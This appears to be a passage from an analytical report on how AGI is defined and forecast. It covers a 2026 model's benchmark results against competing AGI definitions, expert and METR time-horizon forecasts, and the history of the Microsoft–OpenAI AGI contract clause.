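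The detailed results support this explanation. With the standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent at every setting from medium upwards. Extra reasoning made little difference once the model could keep its earlier reasoning, so most of the gap seems to come from memory.

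The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7 percent as the more honest figure. That figure is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, but the score with the adapter seems fairer for comparing them with people, because the human players could also remember what they had just been thinking. Customers also buy the model and the software around it together.

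*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much good surrounding software can help a model. Frieder's system ran an open model on a single graphics processor without internet access, and its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. This score is not directly comparable with Astra's 62.7 because the competition has its own rules and limits, but a much weaker model with well-organised notes evidently did very well.

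Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. Even so, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out much of the rest of human intelligence. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and makes new ones as AI improves. These tests can show that a gap exists, but a system that passes the latest one may have closed the whole gap or only the part that the test covers.

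### The September 2026 claims

When Greg Brockman talked about AGI at Astra's launch, its ARC score was part of the evidence he had in mind. He made several versions of the claim, some stronger than others.

The most careful version is in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. Asked whether AI systems that work with fewer and fewer rules would eventually become uncontrollable, Brockman replied that this was the core of a new phase, and that "in some ways I would say we're into the AGI era now". He said it might have been the previous model, Astra or the next one, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". This is partly a prediction, and it is about what people will be willing to call AGI.

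Brockman went further with reporters. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, writes that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Siegler, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun.

Brockman came closest to naming a standard when Stratechery's interviewer asked whether AGI would require a model that keeps learning. He said the important thing is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stores memories in the model itself or writes them on a scratchpad, and said scratchpads had worked surprisingly well. On this view, 99.9 percent is the right figure for Astra, and a model that scored zero on memory storage, as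 GPT-5 did, could make up for it by taking good notes. This position is reasonable, but he did not say how well a system has to learn or how anyone should check.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was blunter, writing on social media a few days after Astra's launch that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and another 400,000 were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second declaration of the year, and that the first had cited the popularity of AI agents. It is unclear what Astra's release added if AGI had already arrived.

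The AGI Society examined both statements a week after the launch and found that neither "specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI". It added that no generally accepted test exists. Researchers have proposed testing whether a machine can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, earn a degree, or hold down ordinary jobs.

Walsh told Information Age he was very confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, the University of Sydney researcher who objects to OpenAI's economic definition, said she did not believe Astra was AGI because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it by. Her reason counts equally against Brockman's claim and a confident denial, because without a standard nobody can say whether Astra has met it.

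### Astra against several definitions

A better approach is to take the definitions one at a time. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra's most important advance was computer use, meaning the model reads the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard as a person does. Earlier systems mostly needed a purpose-built connection to each piece of software, and many programs have none. According to Fried, OpenAI says Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D scene and fill out a draft tax return.

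OpenAI calls Astra the world's best computer use model. It may well have been, but it was far from reliable in the company's own results, as collected by the AGI Society. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which Huxiu describes as closer to real office work. It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, so small differences between these numbers deserve little weight.

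The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) comes closer to the Charter's idea of economically valuable work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as the human professional did. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. Astra's score is about 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

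A score of 21 percent means that on about four projects in five, the client would have been better off with the professional. This is strong evidence that Astra does not outperform humans at most paid work. The index is demanding, because a project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure. A second human professional would probably score below 100 percent, since some of their work would be worse than the first one's. But the index also leaves out all jobs that cannot be done as remote freelance projects, and many of those would be harder for Astra.

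| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended ability through language | Attempts almost any request | Yes, like the models of 2023 |
| Altman (2025): human level in many fields | Mathematics, science and coding results | Yes, on a loose reading |
| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as a human | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Yes for these games with the adapter, unknown for "any skill" |
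| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | About 21% on the Remote Labor Index | No |
| Hassabis: all human cognitive abilities | Uneven scores, with many abilities untested | Probably not |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | No agreed set of tasks | Cannot be settled |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | Launch results do not cover all ten | Cannot be applied yet |
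| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | No computable score and no threshold | Cannot be applied |

OpenAI's president therefore announced the AGI era with a model that does not meet his company's official definition. The definitions that Astra clearly meets are among the least demanding, and its predecessors had met one of them for three years.

Comparisons like these also depend on counting only what Astra itself can do. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a stronger internal model found the proof, and that Astra formalised and checked it. The result shows a good deal about what OpenAI can build, but abilities split between two systems do not amount to one general system.

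Newer models have since scored much higher on some of these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, again with a provider adapter. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic reports a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. That is about twice Astra's score from two months earlier and more than sixteen times the best score of October 2025. It is still less than half, so on this evidence Fable 5.2 also falls short of the Charter's standard, though by much less. Anthropic also reports that the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These achievements are more relevant to Amodei's idea of powerful AI, which requires outstanding ability in science and engineering, than to ordinary paid work.

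### Were language models already AGI in 2023?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023, three years before the excitement of September 2026, that AGI had already been reached. They pointed out that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas credits this to language, which he described to Musser as an "AGI-complete" task, one that brings general ability with it.

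Human beings seem to be a counterexample, because people who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. In the brain, then, language is a separate faculty. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clear division between language and reasoning, and that they can use other software where they are weak. This plausibly explains why chatbots turned out to be so versatile, but it doesn't show that they were good at the things they attempted, which is why Morris and colleagues rejected the claim.

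Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to the way these systems learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Today's models need much of the internet and vast computing power. Bach's standard demands more than human-level ability and considers how a system acquired its skills, so a machine that could do every job in the economy would fail it if its training had been wasteful enough.

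The ARC results answer part of Bach's objection. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, so it can learn efficiently once it is in use. But it had already trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. It is still unclear how much of its quick learning depends on that training, which ARC Prize's count of moves does not include.

Ben Goertzel, who edited the book that gave AGI its name, has used Astra and found that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He also told Musser that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is an odd argument against AGI, because AGI only has to match people, and Goertzel is a more capable researcher than most. A lack of creativity would matter more, but that claim has become harder to defend for AI in general now that systems are solving famous open problems in mathematics. It could still be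 true of Astra in Goertzel's own work, or of kinds of creativity that are harder to check.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He was delighted that Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, because he had argued for this kind of approach for nearly a decade. These models record what each control does in a compact shorthand. He still denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI. He worried mainly about robustness, and expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

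Astra's results fit that prediction well. It scored nearly perfectly on mathematics problems and on games with definite rules, and did far worse on office workflows and freelance projects. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage also listed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This test at least commits Marcus to a standard in advance, which neither Brockman nor Huang has done.

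The sceptics have the stronger argument if AGI means matching people across most mental work, which is how most researchers and companies have used the term. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that something important changed when machines became able to attempt almost anything. But calling that change AGI leaves no word for the later, more disruptive point when machines can do almost anything well.

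### General at which tasks?

Each side in this dispute has a different set of tasks in mind. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that this is unavoidable, because no system is general in itself. A claim that an agent is AGI has a definite meaning only if the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, how to score performance, and how much time, computing power and other resources the agent may use. Without these, Majumdar writes, strong claims of AGI are "not false but undefined".

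In Majumdar's notation, an agent A with a budget B has generality

G(A; B) = the average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from the distribution μ

where Π is the agent's score on a task and μ describes how likely each task is. Astra's results show how much depends on μ. Suppose the world contained only two kinds of task, problems like those in FrontierMath, where Astra scores 97.6 percent, and projects like those in the Remote Labor Index, where it scores about 21. If nine tasks in ten were mathematics problems, its average would be about 90 percent. If nine in ten were freelance projects, it would be about 29. Nothing about Astra changes between the two calculations.

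Comparing the system with humans does not remove the choice. People differ widely in education, culture and tools, and Majumdar notes that human ability is adapted to a fairly narrow range of tasks. We are good at conversation, for example, but bad at multiplying large numbers. Legg and Hutter's formula includes every environment that a computer could produce, but its weights are also a choice. It gives more weight to environments with short descriptions, and an employer or a government might care much more about some complicated ones.

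Majumdar draws two stronger conclusions. One is that a system can lose its status as AGI after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks, if the change adds tasks on which it fails badly. When the test is an average score, this can only happen to a system that was already close to the pass mark. Replacing one task in a hundred with one the system always fails lowers its average by at most one percentage point. The larger changes that occur in practice, such as the move from examination problems to office work, are more worrying.

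The other conclusion is that no program can inspect any agent's code and always decide correctly whether that agent is AGI. An agent cannot reliably certify itself either. This follows from Rice's theorem, a general result in computer science that applies to almost any interesting question about what programs do. The same theorem rules out a perfect automatic check that software never crashes, but engineers still test software by running it on a sample of cases and accepting some uncertainty about the rest. The Remote Labor Index also works this way.

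## How much do forecasts depend on the definition?

In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers about the future of AI. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the forecasts depended greatly on how they asked the question.

Some of the researchers gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others gave dates for the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues asked both groups when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work such as jury service, where being human matters in itself. Each person attached probabilities to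 three dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

HLMI and full automation are nearly the same event. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same oddity in the 2016 round of the survey, whose 352 respondents put HLMI about 45 years away and full automation 122 years away.

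Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the 69-year gap. Some people may have thought "occupations" included physical work and "tasks" did not, or may have considered adoption despite the instructions. The full automation question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that machines would take over last. People most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field. They may have given later dates because they had just pictured the hardest case. The two definitions differ too little to justify a 69-year gap, so it is mostly evidence about how people answer questions.

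The wording of the question affected forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought HLMI would reach a given probability, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 17 years. The other half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years.

Experts can also disagree widely about a clearly defined target. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent, according to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The researchers in the 2023 survey had expected AI to take 27 years to solve one, but OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes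 problem came after three.

### What each method predicts

The RAND review, published in April 2026, separates three things people mean when they forecast AGI: the first system with the ability, its use in ordinary products and workplaces, and visible effects on the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity gains across American manufacturing appeared two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag for AI may be shorter.

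The main forecasting methods have different targets, as the figures in the review show.

| Method | What it predicts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025) | AI's effect on society | Comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040 |
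| Metaculus, a forecasting website (early 2026) | Feats that a judge can check | Median of about 2033 |
| Biological Anchors model (2020) | Enough computing power for AI as transformative as the industrial revolution | Median of about 2050, or about 2030 with newer data |
| Extrapolation of task lengths | Software projects lasting a week | Late 2020s, or as early as late 2026 |

These targets are easy to mix up, and the review does so when it compares the survey's two dates. It describes HLMI as the ability to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That wording comes from an older survey and sets a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

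Questions on forecasting websites need conditions that somebody can check, and a checkable list of feats is usually easier to meet than the broader idea of AGI, so the forecast dates are probably too early for AGI in the Charter's sense. Metaculus has both a "weak" and a "strong" AGI question. The review reports that forecasts on such questions shrank from about 50 years to about five as of 2025, even where the conditions include robotics. The website's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2020 and moved nearly four decades earlier in six years. The questions' conditions were fixed, so the dates moved because forecasters changed their minds about the technology.

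### From task lengths to dates

METR's brief on AGI uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert could, even "complex, months-long projects". This definition suggests a way to calculate a date for AGI. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the system completes at a stated success rate. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR timed skilled contractors on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then ran AI models on the same tasks, fitted a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster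 than a person would.

If the horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it reaches a target length T after

d × log2(T/H) months.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is far from the newest model, but its horizon was well within the range that METR's tasks could measure. METR put it at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50 percent success. At 80 percent it was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that collects METR's figures. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 73 times the 50 percent horizon, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that comes to 25 months, and AI reaches month-long tasks in August 2027. The same calculation for a year of work (2,000 hours), for 80 percent success and for a slower doubling gives these dates:

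| Target | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 50% | August 2027 | March 2029 |
| One month of work | 80% | June 2028 | August 2030 |
| One year of work | 50% | November 2028 | April 2031 |
| One year of work | 80% | September 2029 | September 2032 |

Moving the target from a month to a year takes 3.6 more doublings whatever the starting point, which is 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 adds 10 months at the faster rate and 17 at the slower. Two people who agree about GPT-5 and the speed of progress could therefore give dates two to three and a half years apart if their definitions differ in both ways.

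Even an 80 percent success rate is low for work that nobody will check. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. But if GPT-5's curve kept its shape up to 99 percent, its horizon at that level would be about half a minute. On the same assumption, and at the faster rate of growth, models would not complete month-long tasks 99 percent of the time until May 2030.

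Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, put the recent doubling time at four to four and a half months, and a later model supports the faster rate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5. Projecting from GPT-5, its 50 percent horizon should have been about 6.5 hours if horizons doubled every four months, or 4.1 hours if they doubled every seven. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), which includes the first figure but not the second. Ajeya Cotra, who created the Biological Anchors model and now works at METR, had guessed in January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

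Newer models make poor starting points because their intervals are so wide. Starting from Opus 4.6, at the faster rate, models would reach 50 percent success on month-long tasks in May 2027, but the interval runs from July 2026, which has already passed, to October 2027. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

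### What the extrapolation assumes

Errors in measuring the horizon have a modest effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known. Plausible systematic errors changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

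The doubling is much less certain to continue at a steady rate. The formula treats every doubling as equally hard, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that some are easier than others. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth may have come from crossing this easier range. But AI that helps build its successors could make the doublings come faster.

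The choice of tasks matters most for AGI. METR's original tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a computer can grade. The people METR timed were also new to each project, like freelancers, and someone who already knew the project would often be quicker. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. It also found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Suppose the horizon for some kind of office work is a hundred times shorter than for software and doubles just as quickly. AI would then reach any given task length in that work 6.6 doublings later than in software, which is more than two years at the faster rate and nearly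 four at the slower. METR's trend gives dates for software, so a definition of AGI that covers "most economically valuable work" needs a later date.

### Milestones in place of AGI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose definition of superintelligence Todd quotes, avoids some of this by forecasting several milestones. Kokotajlo and colleagues define the first, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The Superhuman AI Researcher is the equivalent for research staff. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is more than most definitions of AGI require.

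These milestones are clearer than "AGI", but still open to interpretation. Todd describes an Automated Coder as able to "fully automate" a project's coding. That could mean that a company forced to choose would keep its AI over its engineers, or that the engineers would no longer be useful. The first could happen years before the second.

Linking a milestone to a time horizon also takes judgement. Daniel Kokotajlo at first assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80 percent horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, the cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. This and other changes moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) were unsure which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite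 one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies.

### What company leaders predict

Some of the differences between company leaders' forecasts come from their definitions of AGI. Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that AGI was here or arriving, without naming a test. According to Todd, Demis Hassabis said early that year that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", which would be about 2031. A system could easily be general enough for Brockman in 2026 and still lack some of the human abilities that Hassabis requires.

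The difference between Hassabis's and Dario Amodei's forecasts is harder to explain by their definitions. According to the RAND review, Amodei predicted at Davos in January 2026 that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates across multiple fields within one to two years. Anthropic had told the US government in 2025 that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei sets a higher standard of skill than Hassabis but expects AI to meet it several years earlier.

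Uneven abilities might explain part of this, since an AI could do prize-winning biology and still lack something every adult can do. But Amodei's powerful AI also works alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies. If it existed in 2027, those copies could presumably help fill the remaining gaps, and it would be surprising if that took until 2031. So Amodei and Hassabis probably also disagree about how fast the technology is moving. The evidence so far suggests that powerful AI had not arrived by September 2026. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that month and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, which a "country of geniuses" ought to manage.

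Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He thinks language models cannot reach it because they lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. He and Amodei would disagree under any definition, since Amodei expects models that are good at coding and research to produce the next generation of models. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that an AI would be smarter than the smartest human within about two years. That time has now passed, but nobody can say whether he was right without a test for "smarter".

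### How fast is AI speeding up AI research?

Forecasters disagree even about a single milestone. In early 2026, Todd gave a 25 percent chance that AI able to automate AI research would exist before 2029. In August, Kokotajlo gave about 50 percent for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is nearly the same milestone. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that everyone in the group now expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

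Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that by November at under 4 percent.

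METR's range is wide enough to support very different forecasts. A milestone two years away at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, and 8 months at three times. Outsiders also can't properly check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues also get different dates from different methods. Their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, whereas extrapolating from staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.

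The February date depends on how good AI is at judgement, such as choosing which experiments are worth running. In a typical run of the model, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR's November update gives some reason to doubt this. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is only one task, but a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to do this kind of work well, so the later dates in the group's range look more plausible.

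The group's record does not settle the matter either. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. On METR's estimate, however, the speed-up of research, on which the rest of the scenario depends, is five months ahead of the scenario.

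How much the definition of AGI matters depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, within about a year of AI taking over AI research. If that happens, AI would meet most of the developers' definitions within months of each other. If AI stays weak at judgement and messy work, it could meet them many years apart. Definitions that include physical work might be met later still, because they also require building robots.

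## What happened to contracts and promises that depended on AGI?

When a contract's terms depend on whether AGI has arrived, both sides must accept the same answer, and a range of forecast dates isn't enough. Microsoft and OpenAI had such a contract for almost seven years. Its AGI clause, which would change the companies' rights once OpenAI reached AGI, went through several versions before they replaced it with dates and sums of money. In its Charter, OpenAI also made the public a promise that depends on AGI, the stop-and-assist clause, but has never made it precise.

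### The 2019 licence

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. OpenAI (2019) said it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Fortune (2019) pointed out that some of the cash might therefore return to Microsoft as payments for computing.

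A clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft excluded AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built it. Declaring AGI would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology for itself, while Microsoft would have lost the product it had paid to help create. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes the clause more broadly, as ending Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology altogether.

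OpenAI's nonprofit owed its first duty to humanity, and the clause was meant to keep AGI from belonging to a company that owed its duty to shareholders. But OpenAI had the power to declare AGI and would gain from doing so. Microsoft's main protection was that OpenAI depended on its money and computers, and would have risked both by declaring AGI too early.

The companies' public statements did not settle what the board should look for. Brockman, who wrote the 2019 announcement, described AGI as a system that matches world experts in "more fields than any one human", like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. OpenAI's Charter, published 15 months earlier, set a much lower standard. A system could meet it by doing most paid work slightly better than the people now doing it, without matching a world expert in any field.

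### The $100 billion test

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed on a more concrete criterion in 2023. Willison quotes a report by The Information, based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. It said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this criterion was added to a definition much like the Charter's, so the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

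The profit test is a poor definition of general intelligence, because a company could earn $100 billion from software that does one thing extremely well. It makes more sense as a contract term. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, and the test meant that Microsoft could not lose its rights until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay those investors in full.

The test also made an early declaration of AGI much harder. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then made $10 billion a year, its profits would not add up to $100 billion until the end of 2038. However, the reported wording required only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have argued that a new system was bound to earn the money eventually. Someone would then have had to judge a business forecast instead of checking accounts.

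Microsoft may have had less to lose than the clause suggests. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If so, Microsoft would have kept access to the technology after a declaration of AGI in, for example, 2027, and the declaration would have affected mainly the commercial terms.

### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm in preparation for a possible stock market listing. Microsoft withheld consent because it wanted the AGI clause removed, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The contract reportedly also barred Microsoft from building AGI itself, so a declaration that AGI had been achieved could have left Microsoft without any.

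OpenAI and Microsoft settled in October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The new terms also made less of the agreement depend on whether AGI had been reached.

| Term | Effect of AGI |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offer its models to software developers through the Azure cloud | End |
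| OpenAI's payment of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | Ends when the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Ends when the panel verifies AGI, or after 2030 if that comes first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Continues through 2032 and includes models built after AGI |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft may use if it builds AGI with OpenAI's technology | Apply only until OpenAI declares AGI |

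OpenAI still had a financial reason to want AGI verified early. If its revenue were $50 billion a year and it owed Microsoft a tenth of that, verification one year sooner would save it $5 billion. Microsoft had a financial reason to want verification later, but it no longer stood to lose access to the models.

An outside panel was an improvement, since neither company could settle the question alone. But The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The companies also did not publish a definition of AGI, and in a joint podcast Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella made clear that they did not share one.

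A panel without a precise definition would have had to choose one, so the result could have depended on which experts were on the panel. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, for example, would have been much readier to verify a claim than Rebecca Johnson, and OpenAI and Microsoft would have strongly disagreed about which of them to choose.

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" when the time came, according to The Decoder. Leaving a term undefined is harmless in a research goal, but in a contract it lets one side set the standard after seeing the result.

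### From AGI to fixed dates

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, one of Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same". The contract therefore defined AGI, although the companies had not published a definition when they announced the panel.

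OpenAI now had another reason to declare AGI. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. But Microsoft remained the exclusive cloud provider for an important kind of access to OpenAI's models, even when requests came through a partnership with Amazon. A verified declaration of AGI would have ended this exclusivity. OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft instead of trying to persuade a panel that it had achieved AGI.

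On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement with Microsoft that lets it sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

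Under these terms, nobody has to declare AGI. OpenAI got the freedom it wanted without having to prove anything about its models, and Microsoft's payments can no longer be cut short by a breakthrough. Neither company still has a contractual reason to argue about whether AGI has arrived.

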